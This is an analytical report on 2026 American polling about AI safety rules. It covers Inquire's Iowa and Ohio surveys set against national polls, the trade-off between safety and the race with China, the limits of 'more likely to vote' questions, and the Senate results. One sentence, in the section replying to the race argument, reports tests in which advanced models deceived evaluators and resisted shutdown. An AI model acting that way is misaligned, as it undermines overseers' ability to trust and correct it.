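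This kind of question draws less support for regulation than Inquire's because it offers a comfortable middle answer. It also requires respondents to have some idea of how much regulation already exists. A voter who wrongly assumes that the government tests every new model may answer "about right" and still be angry to learn that companies can refuse testing. Even so, the result is a reason for caution about reading Inquire's percentages as a demand for new laws. Among Republicans in the Annenberg Public Policy Center survey, 53% said there was too little regulation, while 46% said about right or too much.

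Few people in any of these polls thought regulation had gone too far. RealClearPolling's *To AI or Not To AI?* cites the highest share, which comes from an older Pew survey, conducted in 2024. In that survey, 21% were on the "too far" side and 58% were on the "not far enough" side.

Doubt about the government's competence was much more common. In the January Fox News poll, 63% of registered voters lacked confidence in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly. Fox News also reported that voters had been divided the month before over who should oversee the technology, with 28% choosing the industry itself, 26% state governments and 24% Congress. Someone can want safety tests and still expect the federal government to run them badly. Opponents of a bill could appeal to that doubt even if they could not persuade many voters that AI needs no rules.

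### The results side by side

| Question | Population | Date in 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inquire: government safety testing before deployment | Likely voters, 501 in Iowa and 504 in Ohio | 19–22 October | 85% Iowa, 87% Ohio |
| Program for Public Consultation: government-designed test for new programs that make important decisions | Adults, 2,000 in Iowa and 600 in Ohio | 27 May–23 June | 80% Iowa, 76% Ohio |
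| Ohio State University: regulate to prevent harm even if it slows innovation | 501 Ohio adults | 14 April–12 May | 71% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll: independent safety standards even if they slow development | US adults | Released 30 September | 86% support, 9% oppose |
| Reuters/Ipsos: stricter government regulation of AI | US registered voters | 30 September–5 October | 80% of Democrats, 61% of Republicans |
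| Fox News: put the public interest or innovation first | 1,002 US registered voters | 15–18 May | 80% public interest, 19% innovation |
| AP-NORC: pace of AI development | 2,140 US adults | 24–28 September | 64% too fast, 8% too slow |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center: amount the government has done to regulate AI | 1,330 US adult citizens | 17 February–20 March | 65% too little, 8% too much |
| The Center Square: amount of government regulation of AI | 2,585 US registered voters | 1–4 June | 45% too little, 13% too much |

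The first four rows show support for rules to make AI safer, ranging from 71% to 87%. The figures below them measure whether people want more regulation, how they rank goals, or what they think about speed, so they can't meaningfully be averaged with the others. None of these national polls tested parental controls, chatbot disclosure or a ban on chatbot relationships with minors, so they can't confirm Inquire's results on those measures.

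### Whether Iowa and Ohio differ from the country

Iowa and Ohio look typical in the Maryland surveys. Support for the government-designed test in each state was within two points of the national figure. Support ranged from 71% to 85% across the 11 states and 28 congressional districts in the project, according to the Program for Public Consultation's *Common Ground 2026* (2026). Iowa's four-point lead over Ohio is within the margin of error, as was Ohio's smaller lead in Inquire's poll.

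Audits are a possible exception. Ohio was seven points below the national figure of 74%, and the margin of error on that difference is about five points. Iowa was four points below, about the size of its margin. But with seven proposals in two states, one or two gaps like these could easily arise by chance, and the national survey took place three months before the state surveys.

On specific rules, Democrats and Republicans also seem to differ as little in Iowa and Ohio as they do elsewhere. The gap between them on the government-designed test was one point in Iowa, two in Ohio and four nationally. It was much wider on broader questions: 19 points on stricter regulation in the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 22 on the pace of AI in the AP-NORC poll and 24 on whether the government had done too little in the Annenberg survey. Because Trump was president and opposed slowing AI down, Republicans who criticised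 the government's record were also criticising their party's leader, but they could approve of a test for new programs without doing so.

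## Do voters of both parties put safety rules ahead of winning the AI race?

Yes, although in Inquire's poll Republicans did so by a much smaller margin than other voters. Half of Iowa's Republicans and 56% of Ohio's chose safety measures over fewer regulations. Among everyone else in the two states, safety measures probably won by at least four to one. Inquire did not ask voters whether they would accept losing to China.

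### The case for putting the race first

Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) quotes Trump as saying that the United States needs AI more powerful than any other country's and is in "a race to achieve global dominance" in the technology. Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future.

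AI companies made the same case that spring. OpenAI told the White House in March 2025 that America's lead was narrow and shrinking, and asked for relief from state AI laws. In May its chief executive, Sam Altman, told senators that requiring companies to get government approval before releasing a model would be disastrous for American leadership.

The argument starts from the fact that advanced AI is useful for espionage and war as well as business. In April 2026 Anthropic had a model, Claude Mythos, that could find and exploit weaknesses in widely used software. Anthropic gave access only to selected partners working on defence, according to the AI Policy Institute. If a Chinese company had built such a model first, American banks and hospitals might have had no head start in fixing their software.

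A small lead is also easy to lose. If American companies are six months ahead, a three-month safety review uses up half their lead. The loss could grow, because companies use each model to help build the next. American rules do not bind developers in China, so if the United States slowed down alone, the most powerful systems might come from there, and Americans would be no safer. For that reason, someone who is very worried about dangerous AI could still oppose a strict testing law.

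Senator Ted Cruz and David Sacks, Trump's former chief AI adviser, are among those who have warned that the country could lose its lead because of regulation, according to Swartz's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026). Trump argued again in September 2026 that the United States must beat China, according to Raw Story's *'People despise Trump' on red hot issue sweeping the nation* (2026).

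By then Trump had less support from the industry. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports that leaders of companies building the most advanced models were calling for a slowdown so that regulation could catch up, and that he resisted because of China. Others in the industry still warned that rules could put the country at a disadvantage, according to the Washington Examiner's *Artificial intelligence agency and safety rules have overwhelming support, poll shows*.

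### The replies

One reply is that sensible rules would reduce the US lead over China little or not at all. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in January 2025 for strict limits on chip exports to keep China behind. That June he called on Congress to make AI companies disclose how they test for dangers. A country can do both, and the export limits may affect the race much more than the disclosure rules.

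A test before public release also leaves a company free to use the model internally, so work on the next model can continue. Since 2023, China has itself required many chatbots to pass a security assessment before public release, though the assessors look largely for forbidden political content. Safety rules that guard against the theft of model weights would even help protect the lead, because a company that spends billions of dollars on a model gains little over China if Chinese spies can copy the weights.

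The other reply is that safety is worth some delay. The AI Policy Institute notes that supporters of regulation point to controlled tests in which advanced models deceived their evaluators and resisted shutdown. If nobody can reliably control such a system, building it first has little value. Stephanie Stewart, a science teacher in Utah, told the Associated Press that she did not accept the reasoning that "they're doing it, so we have to do it," Fortune reports.

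These replies are more convincing for some rules than for others. Publishing a safety plan, as California requires of large developers, takes a company little time. A law that let officials hold back a model for months could use up much of a short lead. The argument about control is also incomplete, because American restraint does not stop a Chinese company from building the same uncontrollable system.

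### What Inquire asked voters to give up

The loss mentioned in Inquire's question, being "not always first", could mean falling behind for a few months. Trump warns of something much worse, a rival that overtakes the United States and stays ahead. A voter could agree with his warning and still choose safety measures in this poll. The headline on Stanciuc's article, that voters back safety measures "over winning the AI race", is therefore a stronger claim than the question supports.

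The other option combined putting innovation first with having fewer rules, so someone who was happy with the existing rules but wanted no more of them had no good answer.

Many of the voters who chose safety measures also wanted to keep dangerous AI from foreign rivals. In Iowa, 67% chose safety measures and 94% wanted to keep the most dangerous AI out of enemy hands. At least 61% must have held both views, since only 6% did not support the second. The same calculation gives at least 60% in Ohio. Swartz reports similar national results from March 2025, when majorities wanted to maintain America's lead and slow China's AI development, and a majority also preferred stricter rules at home even if those rules made American companies less competitive.

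### The same choice in other polls

The polling firm Change Research ran the hardest test in April 2026. It told 2,702 registered voters that stricter rules might give China the lead, and a majority still chose stricter rules. More Republicans wanted regulation than opposed it, though Swartz describes a clear gap between the parties without giving percentages for either.

In December 2025, Fox News asked voters to choose between "rapid advancement" to keep a global lead over China and other nations and "careful development" to address risks at home. They chose careful development by 80% to 19% (Fox News, 2025). In May 2026, Fox News asked a question that did not mention China, and voters favored protecting the public interest over promoting innovation by the same 80% to 19%. Mentioning China evidently did not create a majority for speed. But the December question did not say that careful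 development would mean losing the lead, and voters may have hoped to have both.

Concern about China may have affected which voters wanted to go faster. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports that in December, people aged 65 and over were more likely than those under 30 to favour forging ahead. In May, under-30s were more willing to put innovation first. Pew Research Center found in June that 56% of people aged 65 and over thought it extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in AI, compared with 26% of those under 30. Older voters may be warier of AI in general but more worried about China, although comparing two differently worded polls can only suggest this.

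*Trump and AI* (2026), which names no sponsor, reports a September survey of 1,007 likely voters on whether they prioritised safety or innovation in AI. Safety led by 76% to 12% overall and by 73% to 18% among Republicans. Respondents could choose safety without accepting any loss or any particular rule, so the result is better evidence of what they value than of what they would give up.

Voters had expressed similar views two years earlier. In June 2024 the AI Policy Institute asked them to choose between a careful, controlled approach and moving as fast as possible to be the first country with extremely powerful AI. TIME reported that three-quarters of each party chose the careful approach. The question presented that approach as a form of national defence, describing it as a way to keep dangerous tools from terrorists and foreign adversaries.

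| Poll | Alternative to safety or caution | All voters | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inquire, Iowa, October 2026 | Innovation first with fewer rules | 67–24 | 50–39 | Not reported |
| Inquire, Ohio, October 2026 | Innovation first with fewer rules | 67–26 | 56–38 | Not reported |
| *Trump and AI*, September 2026 | Innovation | 76–12 | 73–18 | 80–10 |
| Fox News, May 2026 | Promoting innovation | 80–19 | 77% for the public interest | 83% for the public interest |
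| Change Research, April 2026 | Possibly giving China the lead | Majority for stricter rules | More for than against | More support than among Republicans |
| Fox News, December 2025 | Rapid advancement to stay ahead of China | 80–19 | Majority for careful development | Majority for careful development |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2024 | Being first to get extremely powerful AI | Not reported | 75% for the careful approach | 75% for the careful approach |

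Republicans in Iowa and Ohio were much less keen on safety measures than Republicans nationally. The phrase "fewer regulations" may be one reason, because many Republicans favour less regulation of business in general. Many people who want fewer rules would not want to abolish them all, and when the AI Policy Institute asked people in June to choose between mandatory standards and no regulation, 77% of Republicans chose the standards.

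Voters also disagree about who is ahead. In Pew Research Center's June survey, 36% of Americans thought China was more advanced in AI, 12% thought the United States was, and 18% considered them about equal. Most of the rest weren't sure. People who think China already leads may be less moved by warnings about losing the lead, or they may see more reason to hurry.

### How far apart the parties are

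According to Inquire's memo, the parties disagree about AI but not about safety rules. Stanciuc reports no figures for Democrats or independents, but the published totals allow an estimate. If Republicans were 40% of each sample, about 78% of the other voters in Iowa and 74% in Ohio must have chosen safety measures.

The gap between Republicans and other voters is therefore about 28 points in Iowa and 18 in Ohio, too large for sampling error to explain. The exact share of Republicans in the sample makes little difference. If it were between 35% and 45%, the gap would be 26 to 31 points in Iowa and 17 to 20 in Ohio. The gap between Republicans and Democrats alone is probably wider, since the other voters include independents. These estimates assume that the party figures and the totals come from the same question, as Stanciuc's account suggests.

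On the same assumption, Republicans made up about 65% of the Iowans and 58% of the Ohioans who put innovation first. A Republican senator who opposes AI rules would therefore be siding with a minority of voters, most of them Republicans.

The memo may be more accurate about the ten individual measures. When total support is very high, opposition must be low in both parties. If 94% of Iowans wanted to keep AI from enemies and Republicans were 40% of the sample, as assumed earlier, at least 85% of Republicans must have wanted it, even if every other voter did. The table applies the same calculation to the measures with published totals. Stronger parental controls, for example, had 90% support in Iowa and 93% in Ohio.

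| Measure | Lowest possible Republican support, Iowa | Lowest possible Republican support, Ohio |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the most dangerous AI out of enemy hands | 85% | 83% |
| Stronger parental controls | 75% | 83% |
| Government testing before deployment | 63% | 68% |
| Chatbots must disclose that they are AI | 53% | 63% |

Actual Republican support was almost certainly higher than the minimum, because other voters did not all support the measures. Total support for the bans on chatbot relationships with minors and on self-harm instructions was 73% to 77%, which puts minimum Republican support at only 33% to 43%. The totals alone therefore do not prove that most Republicans supported those two measures.

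The memo also makes the parties sound more divided over AI itself than other polls suggest. In the AI Policy Institute's June survey, Republicans were more concerned than excited about AI by 52% to 23%, and Democrats by 61% to 14%. The two parties lean the same way on both AI and the rules for it, though Democrats lean more strongly.

### Why Republicans may like AI more and still want rules

Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026) reports that 46% of Americans viewed AI favourably in early October and 45% unfavourably. Republicans viewed it more favourably than the public as a whole. People hoped AI would bring medical advances and help stop cyberattacks, but were concerned about threats to safety and security.

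Of the possible reasons for Republican support, national security has the best evidence. In the AI Policy Institute's June survey, 72% of Republicans supported export controls on AI, compared with 61% of Democrats, and 71% supported cybersecurity requirements for developers, compared with 65%. In 2024, 73% of Republicans and 59% of Democrats told the institute that exporting powerful models to potential adversaries should be illegal. Pew Research Center found that 54% of Republicans considered it extremely or very important for the United States to lead in AI, compared with 34% of Democrats.

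Republican voters may see keeping AI secure as part of winning the race. That would explain why the party more concerned about China supports so many rules, but no poll here asked Republicans for their reasons. It would also be a weaker explanation for their support of rules that would delay American models.

Concern for children probably matters too, although the evidence is thinner. In 2025 the Republican pollster Kristen Soltis Anderson found that voters were worried about the dangers of AI-generated content to children and teenagers (*New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban*, from Common Sense Media, which campaigns for children's safety online). In Inquire's poll, parental controls were far more popular than a ban on chatbot relationships with minors. Republicans may prefer to let parents decide, but this can't be confirmed unless Inquire publishes the party figures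 for both measures.

The evidence on distrust of technology companies is mixed. Gold reported in September that voters of both parties wanted the American public, not billionaires in Silicon Valley, to decide the future of AI. But few people would choose billionaires when asked a question like that, and the poll was for a new organisation launched by Alex Bores, whom the AI industry had opposed when he ran for Congress. *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, from the Institute for Family Studies, reports a survey of almost 6,200 people that focused on five Republican-leaning states and Michigan. Most respondents wanted strong rules and penalties for AI companies that cause harm.

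When Fox News asked voters in December 2025 whom they trusted most to regulate AI, the most common answer was the technology industry. Only 11% chose the president, and another 11% thought AI should not be regulated. Republicans may distrust the companies and still doubt that the federal government would regulate AI any better.

Many Republicans also had no firm view of Trump's record on AI. In the September survey, 77% of them approved of his performance as president but only 40% approved of his handling of AI, while 42% were not sure. When Republicans were asked what he put first, 42% said innovation, 28% said safety and 30% did not know. Most Republicans could therefore choose safety without feeling that they were rejecting their president. Many of the party's candidates also disagreed with Trump on technology by then, according to ABC News' *Trump breaks with many Republican midterm candidates,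 voters on key tech issues* (2026). If he campaigned hard against a particular safety bill, Republican voters' support for it could fall well below what these polls found.

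## Does support for the measures change how people vote?

Support for the measures probably changes very few people's votes, though a few votes can decide a close race. Stanciuc reports that in each state, over 70% of Inquire's respondents said they would be more likely to vote for a Senate candidate who supported such measures. But people often answer such questions to show approval, and in national surveys that summer only 1% or 2% of likely voters called AI the country's biggest issue.

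### What "more likely" can mean

Some voters may say that a candidate's support for AI safety measures would make them more likely to vote for that candidate, even when it wouldn't change their vote. For example, an Iowan who always votes Democratic and wants chatbots to be safe for children might answer "more likely" because "no difference" sounds as if she doesn't care about the children. The poll would then count her among the voters whom the issue could win over.

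The question also leaves out most of what voters weigh on election day. Its candidate has no name, party or record, so respondents can imagine somebody they already like. The question mentions no issue except AI, whereas a real candidate who wants AI testing also has positions on abortion, taxes and Donald Trump.

People readily say that a candidate's support for a policy would make them more likely to vote for that candidate. In Puck's *July 2026 Omnibus Topline* (2026), a national survey of 1,004 likely voters, 61% said this about a candidate who wanted higher taxes on high earners. Yet 70% of the same sample said they would "definitely" vote for the Republican or definitely for the Democrat in their congressional race. Even if all of the other 30% said "more likely" on taxes, at least about 31% of the sample must have said it after they had already decided how to vote. Only 16% chose "no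 difference", so offering that option does not solve the problem.

Stanciuc gives no figure for the Iowans and Ohioans who said "less likely" or "no difference".

### Testing the question against experiments

*Asking About Attitude Change* (Graham and Coppock, 2021) found nearly 200 questions of this type in American polls from 2017 and 2018. The pollsters most often asked how a candidate's policy position would affect support, as Inquire did.

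For any one voter, the effect of learning about a candidate's position is:

effect = support if the voter knows the position − support if the voter does not know it

A "more or less likely" question, which Graham and Coppock call the change format, asks people to work out both amounts but report only whether the difference is positive or negative. Graham and Coppock suspected that many people instead report the first amount, how much they support the candidate. Psychologists call this response substitution. For example, a diner who liked the service at a restaurant but hated the food may rate the service as terrible.

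One of their examples is a 2017 poll about Roy Moore, a Republican Senate candidate in Alabama who faced allegations of sexual misconduct against underage women. In the poll, 29% of registered voters said the allegations made them more likely to support him. Most presumably meant that they supported him anyway.

To measure the error, Graham and Coppock compared people's answers with the results of randomised experiments. One involved Tony Cornish, a former Republican state legislator in Minnesota whom few people elsewhere had heard of. Some respondents read a short profile that included a colleague's accusation of sexual harassment, then said whether the accusation made them more or less likely to support him against a moderate Democrat. Others read the profile with or without the accusation and rated their support on a seven-point scale. Because assignment to the two versions was random,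 the difference between their average ratings is an unbiased estimate of the accusation's effect.

Among Democrats, 87% said that the accusation made them less likely to support Cornish, while 57% of Republicans said it made no difference. In the experiment, however, Democrats' support hardly changed, probably because their support for a Republican was already low, while Republicans' support fell by two points on the scale.

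Graham and Coppock ran ten such comparisons and analysed each party separately, which gave 20 results. The change format got the direction of the effect wrong in 12 of them, whereas random guessing would be expected to get ten wrong. But the samples were small. Only 53 Democrats and 37 Republicans answered the change question about Cornish first, according to the paper's *Errata*. Some of the true effects were also close to zero, so the direction the experiment found for them was partly luck. For both reasons, the 12 errors are a poor guide to how often polls in general get the direction wrong.

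A further test supports the explanation. Some respondents rated their support before answering the change question, so they could express approval or disapproval first. This cut the share who reported any change by 10 percentage points. The drop was much larger for a list of provisions in Trump's 2017 tax law. Among Republicans, 70% said the list made them more supportive of the law, but only 30% said so after rating the law first. In the experiment, the list had little effect on either party.

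### A better way to ask

Graham and Coppock recommend the "counterfactual format," in which the pollster asks how much a person supports something, then how the person would have answered without knowing a particular fact. The difference between the two answers is the person's own estimate of the fact's effect.

In a late 2019 test of this method, 4,034 Americans rated their support for impeaching Trump on a seven-point scale. They then rated it again, imagining they didn't know that he had withheld military aid from Ukraine while urging its president to investigate the Biden family. About 72% gave the same rating both times, and the average difference was 0.16 points.

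Inquire could have adapted this by telling half its Iowa respondents that one of the two Senate candidates supported mandatory government testing, then asking them to choose between the candidates. The other half would have chosen without hearing anything about AI. Comparing the two halves would have been an ordinary experiment. Inquire could then have asked each half to imagine being in the other's position.

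The counterfactual format got the direction wrong in three of the 20 comparisons, and in six its estimate differed from the experimental result by more than chance would explain. These comparisons slightly overstate the format's accuracy, because its estimates use some of the same answers as the experiment.

Trump's criminal conviction in May 2024 provided a harder test, because researchers were already interviewing the same people every few weeks. Walker, who studied it with Alan Gerber, Gregory Huber and Mackenzie Lockhart, could compare three kinds of evidence on Trump's supporters:

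- Before the verdict, about 10% said they would vote for him if the jury acquitted him but not if it convicted him.
- After the verdict, about 60% said that it had made them much more likely to vote for him.
- Their actual voting intentions hardly changed.

The counterfactual question came closer to the actual effect than the change question but still exaggerated it. The milder answers to the change question were nearly useless, since Trump kept 90% of the supporters who said they were somewhat more likely to vote for him and 92% of those who said somewhat less likely.

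Trump's felony conviction changed few votes, but nearly everybody already had a firm opinion of him. Many voters know little about their Senate candidates, so new information about a candidate, such as a position on chatbot disclosure, could have a larger effect, as it did for Cornish among Republicans.

### From 720 answers to a handful of votes

Suppose 720 of 1,000 voters say they are more likely to support a candidate who favours AI safety measures. The inputs below are illustrative, although the first two come from the Puck survey.

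1. Assume that 70% of voters are certain to vote for one party's candidate, and that they are as likely as anyone else to say "more likely". Setting them aside leaves 216 of the 720.
2. Assume that 4% of the remaining voters consider AI one of the two biggest issues. That leaves about nine people for whom AI might outweigh everything else.
3. Assume that half of those nine already lean towards the candidate who favours the measures. The position can then win over only four or five voters.

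Four or five votes in 1,000 is at most half a percentage point. Each of these votes changes the gap between the candidates by one vote if the voter would otherwise have stayed home, or by two if the voter would otherwise have chosen the opponent, because the opponent also loses a vote.

The second assumption matters most and is the least certain. A voter can still choose based on an issue outside their top two if the candidates seem equally good or bad on everything else. The table keeps the other assumptions fixed.

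| Share of uncommitted voters for whom AI could decide the vote | Voters left after step 2 | Votes the position could win | Largest change in the gap between candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 4 | 2 | 0.4 points |
| 4% | 9 | 4 | 0.9 points |
| 10% | 22 | 11 | 2.2 points |
| 20% | 43 | 22 | 4.3 points |

Even the figure in the bottom row is far from 720 votes. All four rows also assume that the candidates disagree about AI and that voters know it. If both candidates support parental controls, for example, voters can't choose between them on that issue.

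### How many voters put AI first

Salience is how much an issue matters to a voter compared with other issues. Pollsters usually measure it by asking people to choose from a list. In Echelon Insights' *June 2026 Omnibus Topline* (2026), 1% of likely voters named AI as the biggest issue facing the country, and another 3% put it second. The Puck survey included the same question a month later.

After the election, the Republican polling firm Cygnal asked people what had driven their votes. Its founder, Brent Buchanan, said AI was "literally the bottom option at one percent" (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*).

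| Survey | Question | AI | Most common answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Echelon Insights, June | Biggest issue facing the country | 1% first, 4% first or second | Cost of living, 29% first |
| Puck, July | Biggest issue facing the country | 2% first, 4% first or second | Cost of living, 29% first |
| Cygnal, after the election | What drove the vote | 1% | Not reported |

These figures show no rise towards November. The difference between June and July is well within the margin of error, and Cygnal asked a different question. No autumn survey repeated the summer question, so a small increase after September's warnings about AI remains possible, but it can't have been large enough to rival the leading issues. In PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026), a survey of people who voted in the midterms, about four in ten named the economy as the country's most important issue and about three in ten named the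 state of democracy.

AI does somewhat better on longer lists of issues, because they measure how issues rank below the top few. Blue Rose Research's *Research on AI Data Centers, Costs, & Pollution* (2026) ranked it 30th of 40 issues in March, but found that its importance was rising faster than any other issue it tracked. Gizmodo, reporting a similar ranking, wrote that AI had overtaken guns, climate change and abortion.

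Large majorities can support AI measures even when few people see AI as a top issue. In the June survey, 68% supported a law limiting AI use to people over 16, but just 1% called AI the biggest issue. Harbath reports in *Artificial Intelligence Voters Want Regulation and Job Protection* that 81% of voters thought it essential or important for 2028 presidential candidates to have a clear plan for AI regulation and job protection.

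### The missing experiment

The best evidence on votes would come from a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between invented candidates whose characteristics are assigned at random. One pair might be a Republican who favours AI testing and restrictions on abortion, and a Democrat who opposes both. After thousands of choices, researchers can compare how often people picked candidates with and without the AI position. Random assignment balances the candidates' other characteristics across the two groups.

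An experiment in which about 800 people each judged six pairs of candidates could measure the average effect to within roughly two percentage points. A good version would report results separately for pairs from opposite parties, since most general elections offer that choice. It would also need a candidate who opposes the rules for a recognisable reason, such as competition with China, because otherwise it would test only whether people prefer safety to danger.

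No experiment of this kind on candidates' AI positions appears to have been published before the midterms, so there is no effect size to compare with Inquire's seven in ten. The closest substitute is a January 2026 Institute for Family Studies survey, in which most respondents said they would vote against candidates over their position on AI. In Republican-leaning states, Trump voters also said they would be more likely to support candidates who protect children from AI and less likely to support those who want to override state AI laws. The contrast between the two positions is useful, but respondents were still predicting their own votes.

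Field experiments on other issues suggest that any effect is usually small. In 2018 the political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 49 of these experiments and estimated that campaign contact and advertising had, on average, no effect on which candidate people chose in general elections. They found an exception when a candidate held an unusually unpopular position and the campaign worked hard to identify voters it could persuade. Outright opposition to AI safety rules might be such a position, given how unpopular it is in most polls. A candidate who merely prefers voluntary testing would be harder to attack.

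### Why AI could still decide a race

Some October polls had Iowa's Senate race within about a point. In a race that close, even the effect shown in the 4% row of the worked example could matter, but so could dozens of other small influences.

Neither party had a secure advantage on AI either. Iowans surveyed by Inquire split evenly, 43% to 43%, over which party they trusted more on it. When the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked whether Kamala Harris would have done better or worse than Trump in eight policy areas, AI regulation drew the largest share of "about the same" answers, 24%. Candidates can still gain or lose a reputation on AI, whereas most voters have long known where the parties stand on abortion. Clara Ence Morse told PBS News that neither party had a line on AI policy yet.

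AI may also affect votes through other issues, and questions about the single biggest issue would miss much of this effect. Someone who blames a data centre for a higher electricity bill will probably tell a pollster that the top issue is the cost of living, and someone who fears losing a job to AI may choose the economy. Mills reports that Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, said voters were less angry about any one use of AI than about a world that felt "less and less in their control".

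Opponents of development won 40 of 41 local contests over data centres in November, according to Mills. Chow (2026) argues in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that anger over data centres also helped Democratic candidates. The local results are weak evidence for that, because a voter can reject a data centre and vote for either party. The contests were also more about land, water and power bills than the safety of AI models.

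Politicians may respond to AI even if few people base their vote on it. By August, candidates in both parties were distancing themselves from data centres, according to Axios' *Data center uproar scrambles the midterm election* (2026). A senator who can't tell which issue will matter in a close race has reason to avoid unpopular positions on every issue. In Cygnal's post-election survey, voters put AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug companies as industries that Democrats should crack down on. Legislators therefore have reason to expect approval for new rules, even from people who based their vote on grocery prices.

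## What part did AI play in the two Senate races, and who won?

Democrats won both seats. Sherrod Brown beat Jon Husted in Ohio by 5.3 percentage points, and Josh Turek beat Ashley Hinson in Iowa by 4.2. AI was a marginal issue in Iowa. In Ohio it came up mostly in arguments about data centres. The rules Inquire had asked about played little visible part in either campaign.

### The results

The latest counts are very similar in the two states:

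| | Ohio | Iowa |
|---|---|---|
| Democrat | Sherrod Brown, 50.2% | Josh Turek, 50.5% |
| Republican | Jon Husted, 44.9% | Ashley Hinson, 46.3% |
| Democratic lead | 5.3 points (250,273 votes) | 4.2 points (57,337 votes) |
| Trump's lead in 2024 | 11 points | 13 points |
| Voters who would have had to switch sides to change the winner | About 125,000, or 2.7% | About 29,000, or 2.1% |

Brown served three terms in the Senate before losing his seat in 2024, and he will complete the last two years of JD Vance's term. Turek is a state representative and a Paralympic gold medallist in wheelchair basketball. No Democrat had won a Senate race in Iowa since 2008, and Turek's victory gave the party control of the Senate, as Clayworth reported in *Josh Turek flips control of Senate with Iowa upset* (2026).

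Observers in Ohio attributed the result to factors other than AI. "The biggest factor right now is that Trump's popularity has plummeted," David Niven, a political scientist at the University of Cincinnati, said before the election. He also pointed to the economy, according to *Sherrod Brown Beats Jon Husted, boosting Democrats’ Senate chances* (Stevenson, 2026). *Sherrod Brown wins Ohio’s 2026 U.S. Senate election* (Zuckerman and Tobias, 2026) credits Brown's emphasis on affordability.

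CNN's exit poll in Ohio fits Niven's account. Brown won 85% of voters who disapproved of Trump's performance (57% of the electorate), and Husted won 93% of those who approved (41%). About half of the electorate had voted for Trump in 2024, and a tenth of that group voted for Brown. These Trump-Brown voters made up about 5% of all voters, nearly twice the share in the last row of the table.

Republicans also lost many races besides the Senate. Democrats won every statewide office in Ohio except auditor, and in Iowa they won several statewide offices and gained seats in both chambers of the legislature. One Senate candidate's position on AI can't explain losses this broad. Iowa Republicans lost legislative seats even though their legislators had passed the state's chatbot law only months earlier.

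### What the candidates said about AI

Voters who supported the ten measures in Inquire's poll had some reason to like Husted, who had a record on similar rules. He had proposed the CHAT Act 2.0 on companion chatbots, and in July 2025 he and 98 other senators voted to remove the ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from the budget bill.

Brown attacked Husted over data centres. One of Brown's advertisements said people had called Husted "the face of data centers in Ohio" and asked who he was really working for, according to WYSU's *Ohio’s US Senate candidates recalibrate their stances on data centers* (2026). Brown also said Husted had pushed the legislature to give the industry $2.5 billion in tax subsidies. As lieutenant governor from 2019 to 2025, Husted had strongly backed a sales tax exemption for new data centres.

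Both men had changed their positions. A decade earlier, Brown had celebrated Amazon's investment in data centres in central Ohio. WYSU reports that Husted said in late July that the state should stop awarding the tax break, and that the companies had "earned that backlash" by failing to explain the benefits or offer to pay local energy bills. Husted thought local governments and residents should decide whether to accept a data centre, and Brown also wanted a local decision. By the autumn they disagreed more about Husted's record than about future policy.

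Brown had also dealt with AI as chair of the Senate Banking Committee, where he held a hearing in September 2023 on its use in financial services. But the advertisement was about buildings, tax breaks and corporate influence, and a voter could agree with all of it without having a view on testing AI models.

Many voters probably did not know about Husted's chatbot bill. In a September poll by Bowling Green State University, a quarter of likely voters wrongly thought Brown was the sitting senator.

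It is harder to tell the Iowa candidates' views on AI from their records. Hinson, a member of the US House, voted in May 2025 for the budget bill when it still contained the moratorium on state AI laws. That is weak evidence of her opinion, because the bill was more than 1,000 pages long and at least one Republican who voted for it, Marjorie Taylor Greene, said afterwards that she hadn't known it contained the moratorium. Turek was a member of the Iowa House when the legislature passed the chatbot law.

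Skinner and Commander (2026), in *Josh Turek defeats Ashley Hinson in Iowa Senate race*, write that the result might show what voters thought about agriculture, the economy and health care.

### What AI super PACs spent

A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give money to candidates or coordinate its spending with them. Two networks of super PACs fought over AI in 2026:

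- **Leading the Future** wants light regulation and a single national set of rules that overrides state laws. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each. Greg Brockman, who is OpenAI's president, and his wife have also given large sums.
- **Public First** wants stronger safeguards. Its donors include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who gave $1 million. Anthropic itself has given millions to a nonprofit associated with the network, on condition that the money does not go to elections.

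Ohio seemed a natural place for such groups to spend. Leading the Future copied its approach from Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that helped defeat Brown in 2024 by spending about $40 million in the state.

But the AI networks spent most of their money earlier and on other races. Together they put $50.7 million into the primaries, according to an analysis of Federal Election Commission records (Sledge, 2026, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*). They spent $21.3 million of that on one House candidate in New York, Alex Bores, whom one network opposed and the other supported. By late October, only 5% of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested races in the general election. Over the whole campaign, AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats, most of it before November (Sataua, 2026, *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared*).

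Leading the Future announced $2 million in spending on Senate races in Louisiana, Montana and Oklahoma before their primaries, according to a Fox News report carried by WFMD. Its largest spending in a competitive general election race was in South Carolina, where two linked super PACs spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, a Republican who lost, as Stan reported in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026). Stan puts the network's general election total at about $10 million, mostly in safe seats. That leaves about $5 million for all other races combined, so the network can't have run a large campaign in Iowa or Ohio.

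One group that favours AI regulation did enter the Ohio race. On 23 October, the day after Inquire finished interviewing, Gold (2026) reported in *Democratic pro-AI regulation PAC spends against Senate Republicans* that the committee Tomorrow Together was spending $2.5 million on advertisements against Husted and Senator Roger Marshall of Kansas, so only part of that money was for Ohio.

That is very little for this race. Semblen's *Ohio Senate 2026*, a tracker of political advertisements, lists about $396 million in spending by outside groups for or against the two candidates. Another count is closer to $300 million. If Tomorrow Together had spent all its money in Ohio, that would still have been less than 1% of even the lower total.

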